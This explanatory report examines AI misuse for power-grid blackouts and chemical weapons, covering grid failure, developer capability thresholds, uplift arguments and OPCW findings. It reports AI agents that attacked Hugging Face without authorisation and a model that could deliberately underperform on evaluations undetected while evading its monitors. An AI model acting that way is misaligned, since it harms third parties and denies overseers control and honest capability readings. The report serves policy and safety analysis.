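# AI misuse for power grid sabotage and chemical weapons: the scenarios, the evidence and expert opinion

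## What the two scenarios are and what makes them catastrophic

People who study the misuse of advanced AI often discuss two scenarios. In one, an attacker uses an AI system to cause a blackout that covers a large region and lasts for days or longer. In the other, a person or group uses an AI system to help them obtain a toxic chemical and use it as a weapon. The systems are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies also use these models to build "agents", programs that operate other software and work through long tasks with little supervision.

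People feared both kinds of attack before today's AI systems existed. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, examined what would follow if hackers blacked out the north-eastern United States. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Syria under Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons without AI. AI might change who can carry out such attacks, how fast and on what scale, and judging that requires a rough idea of what each attack involves.

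### How a grid stays in balance, and how it fails

Generators produce electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution networks bring it to homes and businesses. The grid stores very little electricity. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US bulk power system, explains that customers consume electricity the instant generators produce it, and that each of North America's large interconnected networks is in effect one machine. Supply therefore has to match demand at every moment.

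The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. In North America, the current completes 60 cycles a second. When a big power station stops without warning, the frequency drops. *Keeping the Lights On* (US Department of Energy, 2018) describes the corrections that follow. The other generators respond first, without any control signal. Automatic controls then adjust output, and human operators correct the remaining imbalance. These corrections take from hundredths of a second to minutes. Operators also have to hold the voltage steady, which the department compares to maintaining the blood pressure that keeps veins open so blood can flow.

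These corrections usually work unnoticed, but a cascading blackout begins when they fall short. Protective devices disconnect lines and generators when conditions leave a safe range, to prevent damage to the equipment. Each disconnection protects one component but leaves the rest of the grid with a larger imbalance or a heavier load, which may push the next component past its own limit. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio spread through eastern Canada and then into New York and New England along the links that normally let regions support each other.

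In a more recent case, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, and stopped trains, traffic lights, cash machines and phone connections, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025). A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, found no single cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists several factors that interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession, but does not list sabotage.

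This event shows that a modern grid can collapse in a minute and a half without sabotage. But the operators had it running again in less than a day, so an attacker who wants a catastrophe has to keep the power off as well as start a cascade.

### Office networks and industrial control systems

A power company runs two kinds of computer system. Its office network handles email, billing and records, while its industrial control systems, also called operational technology, run physical equipment such as generators and substations. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains how their priorities differ. In an office network, the main worry is that someone steals or alters data, and a short interruption does little harm. In a control system, human safety comes first, then keeping the process running, and even a momentary stop may be unacceptable.

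Control systems are hard to defend because they are slow to update and stay in use for a long time. An office can restart a computer or install a security update the same day, but engineers who run a control system often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and they and the manufacturer test each update before anyone installs it. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while control equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, so old software stays in use long after its makers have stopped supporting it.

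Other features make industrial control systems hard to attack. Many use proprietary software and communication methods unfamiliar to ordinary computer specialists, and many are custom-built for one site. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants commonly add a safety system, often independent of the main controls, used only to bring the process to a safe state when something goes wrong. NIST says that predicting the physical effects of a change often requires experts in control systems and experts in the process to work together. Its guide is for defenders, but an intruder who wants a particular physical result presumably needs the same expertise.

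Control systems used to be isolated from the outside world, but they become less isolated every year as companies connect them to ordinary networks for convenience. Even so, a report that hackers have "breached a power company" may mean only that they got into its office systems. Hackers with only that access would still have a good deal of work to do before they could black out a city.

### From a toxic chemical to a weapon

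The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons. The treaty's definition of chemical weapons also covers munitions and devices designed to disperse these chemicals, as the campaign group Future of Life Institute notes in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. The remaining threat comes from undeclared state programmes and from groups or individuals who try to make their own weapons.

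*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, divides a chemical weapons effort into five stages. These are research and development, or working out what to make and how; acquisition of materials and equipment; production of the chemical; weaponisation, which turns it into something that can be used to cause deliberate harm; and delivery to the intended victims. Terrorists have often skipped production by using chemicals that industry already makes, but the later stages remain.

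The division matters for AI because a language model works with information. Bajema and Zarka argue that today's AI can directly affect a stage only where someone has turned the relevant knowledge into data, or where computers and machines already do the work. Research fits that description fairly well, but mixing, storing and transporting dangerous substances fit it poorly. Those tasks also require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A model could therefore help a lot with one stage and very little with the next, and an attacker has to complete every stage of the plan.

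### Uplift, and who would receive it

*Uplift* is the usual term for how much an AI system increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot's answer can be alarming and still provide no uplift if it only repeats a textbook the user could already get. *Marginal risk* is the narrower idea of the risk that one AI system adds beyond everything else available, including other AI systems. A model can therefore give a novice real uplift but add little marginal risk if three rival models would have done the same.

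Uplift is also only one ingredient of risk. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula common in national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the attackers' intentions and abilities, vulnerability covers the weak points they could exploit, and consequence covers the resulting harm. Uplift increases threat by improving the attackers' abilities. Because the terms are multiplied, a large gain in ability adds little risk where nobody intends to attack or the target is well protected. The federation warns against taking the equation literally because the terms affect one another, as when attackers adapt to defences.

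The uplift an AI system provides depends on the user's training and resources. A novice has the most to learn from it but also lacks nearly everything else the attack requires. Someone with some training, such as a chemistry degree or a few years in computer security, can recognise a wrong answer and may need help only outside their field. A state has specialists, laboratories and money, and would use AI mainly to work faster and at larger scale.

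These categories can overlap, since terrorists are not always novices. According to the European Leadership Network, the group that called itself Islamic State recruited a specialised team to produce a banned chemical agent in the 2010s. For the grid, the worry is that less capable actors will gain the ability to attack it. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* suggests that AI could put large cyberattacks, until now carried out by states, within reach of terrorist organisations and individuals.

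In all of these cases, a person wants the harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the person typically has to deceive the model about the purpose or find a model that does not refuse. An AI agent that attacks something without authorisation is a different problem. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any outside user tricking them into it. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes those agents as "rogue". Developers need better control over their own systems to prevent such attacks, and limits on what users can obtain to prevent misuse. This report covers misuse, but unauthorised attacks by agents can still be evidence of what the technology can do.

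### What counts as catastrophic

The thresholds in use differ by orders of magnitude. The lowest comes from a database of incidents used in terrorism research. *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a report by scientific advisers at the US National Academies, draws on this database, which flags an incident as being of heightened interest if it involves five or more casualties or meets one of several other tests, such as the use of a recognised warfare agent. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a higher threshold for "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

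Grid analysts use larger damage figures. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes $100 billion in economic damage as its main case. It equates this to about 100 million people losing power for roughly a week, and suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for applying safeguards. The 2015 Lloyd's study describes losses of up to $1 trillion, with 93 million people without power.

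The last two scenarios cover nearly the same number of people, but the highest dollar estimate in one is ten times the estimate in the other. Such estimates depend on how long the power stays off and which knock-on losses the analyst counts, so a dollar figure for a hypothetical blackout means little unless its duration is also given.

Which scenario ranks as worse depends on whether harm is measured in deaths or dollars. A blackout causes mostly financial losses. It also kills people, but largely indirectly, for example when water supplies or transport fail, as both do in the Lloyd's scenario. A chemical attack injures and kills people directly and may damage very little property. Sixty deaths from an attack in a railway station would pass California's threshold, but a blackout that cost businesses several billion dollars might not, because it's unclear whether lost trade counts as damage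 to property.

Among the weapons that AI might help people make, analysts usually rank chemical weapons below biological ones because pathogens can be contagious. A toxic chemical harms the people it reaches but does not spread from them in a growing chain. The number of victims therefore depends on how much of the chemical the attacker has and how well the delivery works, and doubling the harm takes roughly double the effort. A contagious pathogen multiplies inside each person it infects and spreads to others, so a small release could in principle start an epidemic on another continent. The gap is much narrower for biological agents that do not spread between people.

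That ranking compares worst cases, and the record so far suggests the opposite order. According to the National Academies, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials has been extremely rare, but chemicals account for about 76 per cent of cases, counting interest and pursuit as well as use, and have caused the most casualties. Officials using the same data could therefore spend money differently depending on whether they plan for the most likely attack or the largest possible one.

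### How the scenarios entered AI policy

The chemical weapons scenario drew attention first. In 2022 researchers reported that an AI program had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours, and the press was still citing the figure two years later. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring US agencies to examine both AI's possible role in making chemical and other unconventional weapons and the risks it posed to critical infrastructure such as the grid. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

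In spring 2024, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office warned that AI could allow less sophisticated adversaries to carry out cyber or physical attacks on energy infrastructure, according to Utility Dive. But the department's analysts also argued that a grid facing extreme weather and skilled hackers would need AI to find its weak points and speed up recovery. They made this argument in the department's first major report on AI, which E&E News covered in *DOE outlines how AI will shape the grid*.

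In June 2024 the head of the OPCW, Fernando Arias, told a meeting in Berlin that AI "represents a high risk" and was perhaps the most worrying of the new technologies, according to Stickings in *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*. Talks in Rabat that October were to bring scientists and diplomats together on the question. Later that month Hong Li, an OPCW official, said at the United Nations that chatbots might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for chemical weapons, according to Defense News. By then the OPCW had created a working group to study AI for two years from 2025. The group met for the third time in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

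## The case for treating both scenarios as credible now

Many safety researchers and the companies that build the most capable models want strong safeguards in place before anyone proves that AI can help cause a catastrophe. They argue that AI systems are quickly acquiring dangerous skills, and that tests cannot rule out that a new model would give an attacker serious help. If an attack succeeded, nobody could undo the harm. They conclude that developers should act as though a new model could give that help until they have good evidence that it can't.

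This argument can hold even if an attack is unlikely and none has happened yet. That makes it hard to refute but also easy to apply too broadly. It applies better to a chemical weapon than to a blackout.

### From fast progress to precaution

OpenAI's ratings of its own models are one measure of the pace of progress. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, and the rules for deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards. When OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In July 2025 its newest product was still below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that field in February 2026. That September, under 14 months after the July 2025 rating, it rated its new flagship,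 GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI set those thresholds itself, so they are not an independent measure. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, the company has also retired the tests it used to assess whether models reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, because they had become too easy to be informative.

A test shows only what a model did in one setting, with one set of tools and instructions. A more persistent user, or one with better software around the model, may get more out of it, and people keep finding better methods after release. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A newer problem is that models may deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform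 in evaluations without detection.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability, so calling their results a "lower bound" is too simple. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because some of those flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. The argument for precaution still holds, because it depends only on the weaker claim that a reassuring test result is poor evidence of safety.

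Deaths from a chemical attack are plainly irreversible, but the harm from a blackout is less obviously so, since operators may restore power within a day, as they did in Spain and Portugal. OpenAI's rules cover a danger if its harms are felt immediately *or* cannot be remedied, so a blackout's immediate harms can be enough for it to qualify. But calling a grid attack irreversible assumes that the attacker can keep the power off long enough for people to die, or can damage equipment that takes a long time to replace.

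If the possible loss is large enough, even a small probability can justify an expensive precaution. A rough version of the sum is:

p × L × r > C

Safeguards are worth having if they cost less than the expected loss they prevent, which is the chance in a given year that a model enables the attack, multiplied by the loss and by the share of the risk that the safeguards remove. For the $100 billion blackout that GovAI uses as its main case, if that chance were 1 per cent and safeguards halved the risk, they would be worth up to $500 million a year.

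Nobody has measured p. If a nonzero p were enough, the same calculation would justify restrictions on almost any technology. OpenAI limits the argument by tracking a danger only if it can identify a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, can measure the relevant ability, and believes that nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These conditions exclude far-fetched dangers, but they don't provide a value for p.

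OpenAI's bar for severity is high. GovAI's $100 billion blackout might not reach it, and neither would a chemical attack that killed 60 people. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but it designed the two levels for much larger events than most of the chemical attacks terrorists have attempted.

Governments have received similar advice about acting on incomplete evidence. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, according to the report, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The report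 also found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles still held novices back. It found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A capability threshold is a level of ability that the developer sets in advance. Once a model reaches it, the developer must strengthen the safeguards. According to OpenAI's summary, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open up unprecedented ones. The definitions for the two relevant fields, slightly simplified, are as follows.

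| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without a human, if connected to the right equipment. |
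| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone. |

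OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's biology and chemistry threshold uses 2021 as its baseline. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so OpenAI is comparing its models with a world that had search engines and textbooks but no capable chatbots. The threshold therefore measures uplift rather than marginal risk, and a new model could reach High even if its rivals already gave the same help.

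OpenAI deals with that possibility in a separate clause. If a rival releases a model of High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is reasonable on its own terms, since a precaution that no longer prevents anything only burdens the company that keeps it. But it also makes the strength of OpenAI's precautions depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

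Neither cyber definition mentions power grids, but OpenAI lists attacks on industrial systems among the catastrophes that a Critical model might make possible. The higher-level definitions cover chemistry less fully than the lower-level ones. OpenAI's example of a "highly dangerous" new threat is a biological agent, and the condition about working without a human covers only biological threats.

### Biology tests that stand in for chemistry

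OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI called this approach precautionary and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

It reasoned from the trend. Earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and each new one was slightly better than the last. A company that judged each improvement separately might find every one too small to matter and pass the threshold without noticing. This is a good reason to apply safeguards early, but it does not show where the threshold lies or that this model had crossed it.

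OpenAI consulted seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity, who each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring disciplines, who already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the specialists worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

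Fourteen months later, OpenAI put Astra at the same level, again as a precaution. The company relied partly on earlier laboratory studies and on experts' attempts to get dangerous help. It also set four tests, with thresholds based on how well human specialists perform. Models often refuse questions in this field, so OpenAI also calculated what each score would be if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

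| What the test covers | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold. One of the three, from the test of hard-to-find practical knowledge, is above it only if the refusals count as correct. OpenAI also suspects that that test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to be informative, and it may retire both, which would leave one result above the threshold and one below.

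That would be thin evidence that Astra can help a novice make a weapon, but OpenAI claims only that it should treat the model as if it could, and the evidence supports that much better. The company adds that further laboratory studies of how much AI helps people with practical work "may ultimately change this conclusion". For the Critical level, OpenAI gave Astra four more tests, mostly on predicting how proteins and viruses behave, and the model fell short of the threshold on all of them.

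None of these eight tests deals specifically with chemistry. OpenAI gives priority to biology tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible use of limited effort if the aim is to prevent the worst event. But the tests measure chemical risk only if a model's skill at solving virology laboratory problems predicts its skill at helping someone make a toxic chemical, and the published results do not show that it does.

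Astra might be much less useful for chemistry than its label suggests. Conversely, a model might become useful to a chemical attacker before it becomes useful to a biological one, and virology questions would not reveal this. The label "High in biology and chemistry" therefore means that OpenAI has applied safeguards against both kinds of weapon, but it is very weak evidence about chemical uplift, which researchers have to test directly.

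### The Critical finding on Astra

OpenAI's cyber designation has stronger support, because the company first treated Critical capability as possible and later found it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. At this stage the designation was precautionary, like the one for biology and chemistry. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

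The attack on Hugging Face also added to the pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) links it to the early evidence about Astra, although Astra took no part in the attack. After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

By 1 September OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to drop the qualification. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold. The main reason is that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the model could do this "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI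 released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The finding concerns the kind of software that runs on ordinary computers, including those in a power company's offices. OpenAI did not base the designation on an attack against industrial control systems or claim that Astra could cause a blackout.

The episode also shows how much discretion the rules leave OpenAI. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and announced the Critical finding four days later, together with its view that the safeguards were now sufficient. The designation never halted all work, although a reader of the April 2025 framework might have expected it to stop development until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI saw this as precaution working as intended, because it had started to strengthen its safeguards when it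 only suspected the danger. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI decided both when to confirm the danger and when it was under control.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has followed a similar path, making its first precautionary decision in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would provide enough uplift to require its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards. The assessment nominally covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic mainly modelled biological threats.

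Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain known weapons and deploy them. CB-2 concerns new weapons that go beyond the known ones, and Anthropic judges it mainly by whether a model could replace expert researchers or make them much faster. The two levels roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical. Unlike OpenAI's High, CB-1 explicitly includes deployment, so it covers the delivery stage of a chemical attack.

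In June 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to attackers with ample resources, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

A model can save a skilled team a great deal of work without enabling it to make something new. "Below CB-2" therefore means that Anthropic judged the uplift to fall short of a very demanding standard, and the model may still give some uplift, even to experts.

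Anthropic treats several of its models as past CB-1, including Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the public version again has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, which suggests but does not prove that Opus 5 poses no greater chemical risk.

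Much of Anthropic's testing is also about biology. One of its tests for CB-1 is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in work with viruses. As with OpenAI, a label that covers both chemical and biological weapons shows little about what the company knows about chemistry.

### Companies that grade their own models

All of these designations come from companies that sell the models. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders, and outsiders have no vote.

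The company's interests could distort the result in either direction. Reporting that a model is dangerous advertises its power and may encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. But the company can release and earn money from a model it finds safe. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its most dangerous model yet in cybersecurity and also that it was safe enough to release soon, so a cynic could see both interests in the announcement.

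Outside critics have focused on companies' assurances that their models are safe. The online essay *ChatGPT Agent*, whose author runs a website that analyses companies' safety claims, objects that OpenAI's security standard is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model with ASL-3 safeguards, but warned that its decision process was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for later models. Both writers worry that a company will one day declare a dangerous model safe, and neither accuses the companies of exaggerating the danger.

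Defenders of the system can argue that the designations disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, held back training runs and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that only wanted publicity could have gotten it with less disruption. This argument has some force, but a delay of a few weeks is a small sacrifice if it makes a product sound formidable.

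They can also point to outside involvement. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release, and the security company Irregular tested its cyber abilities. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for designating ChatGPT agent as High even without definitive evidence, and for publishing so much detail. But praise for OpenAI's caution does not verify the result. The outside testers also relied on access from OpenAI, which included their findings in its own document.

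The best reply is that people who don't trust the company can check some of the evidence. During its tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it is reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. Outsiders can't check results from private virology question sets in this way, and those results are even further from showing what a model could do for someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

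## The case that the danger is gradual or lies elsewhere

Many specialists in weapons and terrorism are less worried about an AI-enabled catastrophe than the companies that build the models are. Some think AI mostly speeds up work that skilled people could already do and brings everyone else little closer to a chemical weapon. Others accept that a catastrophe is possible but think focusing on it distracts from attacks with guns and bombs, which kill people every year. Some experts hold both views.

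The debate is mostly about chemical weapons and terrorism. The nearest equivalent for the grid is GovAI's suggestion of a lower damage threshold for safeguards.

### An accelerator for people who already have skills

Bajema and Zarka, who divide a chemical weapons effort into five stages, argue in detail that the danger is gradual. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for their year-long study, but the conclusions are their own. They looked five to ten years ahead. After reviewing the literature and interviewing specialists, they wrote a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and developed plausible near-term scenarios.

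The survey deliberately favoured experts who advise or support governments, because much of the literature is speculative and there are few real cases to study. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions. Most of the core chemical questions received 17 to 34 answers, compared with 29 to 53 for the biological ones.

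With only 17 answers, one person's change of mind moves the result by about six percentage points. The published report uses phrases such as "strong consensus" and gives no percentages, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from a large one. The survey is useful as the informed opinion of a few dozen people, but it did not test what any model can do.

These experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". For chemical weapons, they strongly agreed that AI can help predict a molecule's toxicity and design new agents, if it has enough data. They also thought language models could help people find information and deceive suppliers. But they thought it was an overstatement to say AI could automate most stages of production, and they expected it to help less with weaponisation than with acquisition and planning. Someone would still need practical skill, suitable facilities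 and a way to work safely with toxic substances.

The study therefore predicts that AI will be most useful to people with some chemistry background and to those who want to evade export controls. One reason is that chatbots make plausible mistakes, which a chemist is more likely to notice than a novice. Many of the experts went further and said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

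Bajema and Zarka are less consistent about who gains most among people with skills. In the main text they name states with specialists and money, which can train their own models on secret data, but in the appendix on biological and chemical weapons they name "mid-level actors". The difference matters because a state may already be able to make chemical weapons without AI, while a mid-level actor could be a small group with one or two chemists. If AI helps that small group most, an "incremental" effect is less reassuring than it sounds.

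The paper also argues that attackers have little incentive to invent new chemical agents, since many traditional ones already work, and that conventional weapons are usually much easier to get and use. The experts complained that risk analysts expect too much originality from attackers, who mostly stick with methods they know. This argument doesn't depend on how good the models are, but it describes typical attackers, and one unusual group could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

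### How small gains combine

Some simple arithmetic shows why the same AI system could help a trained group much more than a novice. Suppose an attacker has to complete all five stages, and *s* is the chance of completing each one once the earlier stages are done. The chance of completing the whole plan is then:

P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

In an invented example, a novice has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at research and a 30 per cent chance at each of four later stages, which gives an overall chance of about 0.4 per cent. If AI raises the chance at research to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 0.7 per cent. A trained group might have the same 50 per cent chance at research but an 80 per cent chance at each later stage. The same help would raise its overall chance from about 20 per cent to 37 per cent. Both overall chances grow by a factor of 1.8, but the novice gains about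 a third of a percentage point and the trained group gains about 16 points.

The formula also shows how the gradual view could be wrong, because gains that might each look incremental multiply across the stages. Bajema and Zarka list possible uses of AI at every stage, although they expect it to help less with the later ones. If AI made the novice one and a half times as likely to complete each of the five stages, the overall chance of success would rise more than sevenfold, to about 3 per cent.

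However, a single barrier that AI can't lower would keep the total small. If the novice has almost no chance of producing the chemical, help with the other stages makes hardly any difference. The survey doesn't provide probabilities that would show whether at least one stage remains nearly impossible for people without training.

### The OPCW's experts on automated chemistry

The OPCW's working group on AI agrees with much of this but worries more about where chemistry is heading. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and were drawn from universities, industry and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The group heard 26 presentations and worked for one year, to December 2025, although its term was first reported as two years. Its findings, adopted by consensus, were published in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*.

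According to *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Hotchkiss, the advisory board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, the group took a "purely scientific and technical perspective" and left political questions to the OPCW's head and member countries. It therefore concentrated on what the tools can do, while the Vienna study gives a lot of weight to whether anyone wants to use them.

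Both studies predict that AI will help with research and planning. The OPCW group writes that software can now do part of the planning that used to require an experienced chemist, which lowers one technical barrier and saves time.

They differ more on automation. In a "cloud laboratory", customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's machines run the experiment. In a "self-driving laboratory", software also chooses the next experiment. The OPCW group cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. The group worries that these services, combined with design software, could in principle let someone develop a complex molecule without handling any materials. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might then see only part of the activity.

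Bajema and Zarka think that automated chemistry lags behind automated biology because complicated reactions and safety requirements keep people involved. The OPCW group's view is broadly compatible with this. It says that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and cites a review that considers the safety and security concerns manageable if operators act early. They disagree mainly about how soon automation might overcome these obstacles. The OPCW group makes the better case for monitoring the technology, but it doesn't show that an attacker could use such a laboratory today.

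The OPCW group warns that people with limited formal training in chemistry could increasingly use public tools to identify new or hypothetical toxic chemicals. Despite the apparent disagreement, this is compatible with the Vienna findings about novices, because a list of toxic molecules is only an early research result.

The OPCW group also makes the broader claim that AI may make sophisticated chemical capabilities more accessible to people with limited technical backgrounds. The evidence for this is weaker because the article the group cites is about AI and synthetic biology. Like the developers who use virology tests in place of chemistry tests, the group is relying on evidence from biology to support a claim about chemistry.

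The group is generally cautious about how likely misuse is. It says that tools "may" or "could" lower barriers, but doesn't attach probabilities. Hotchkiss and Mousannif summarise its position as "Significant opportunity, with managed risk". "Managed risk" is partly a hope, since it depends on governments, companies and the OPCW acting on the recommendations.

### Signs of misuse and tools for inspectors

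The OPCW group wants the organisation to draw up a list of warning signs with its member countries. It suggests four to begin with:

- someone obtains or makes toxic or treaty-controlled chemicals without a legitimate reason
- someone uses a chemical design platform in unusual ways
- someone hides their identity when making sensitive queries
- someone works rapidly on new precursors, the ingredients for other chemicals, with no clear commercial or research purpose.

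Some of these signs would also fit innocent customers, such as a drug company working quickly on unfamiliar molecules and hiding its interest from competitors. The signs would probably be more useful in combination, and to someone who knows the customer. But the group found that some design tools are available with little or no check on who uses them. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so the group recommends that it keep a list of suppliers and encourage them to adopt better controls.

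A large part of the report is about how AI could help the OPCW. Roughly 90 countries send it declarations about their chemical facilities and activities. These range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and nearly a third of the countries use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff have to enter this information by hand. The group proposes an AI system that would turn the declarations into a searchable database, with experts checking each record. Inspectors could then more easily find mismatches between one country's declared exports of a controlled chemical and another's declared imports.

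AI could also help identify unknown substances. Instruments usually compare a sample's chemical signature with a library of known signatures, but these libraries cover only a fraction of existing molecules. AI can predict signatures for substances that nobody has measured. The OPCW group thinks this would be particularly useful for identifying the nerve agents that countries added to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals in 2020, because little public information about them exists.

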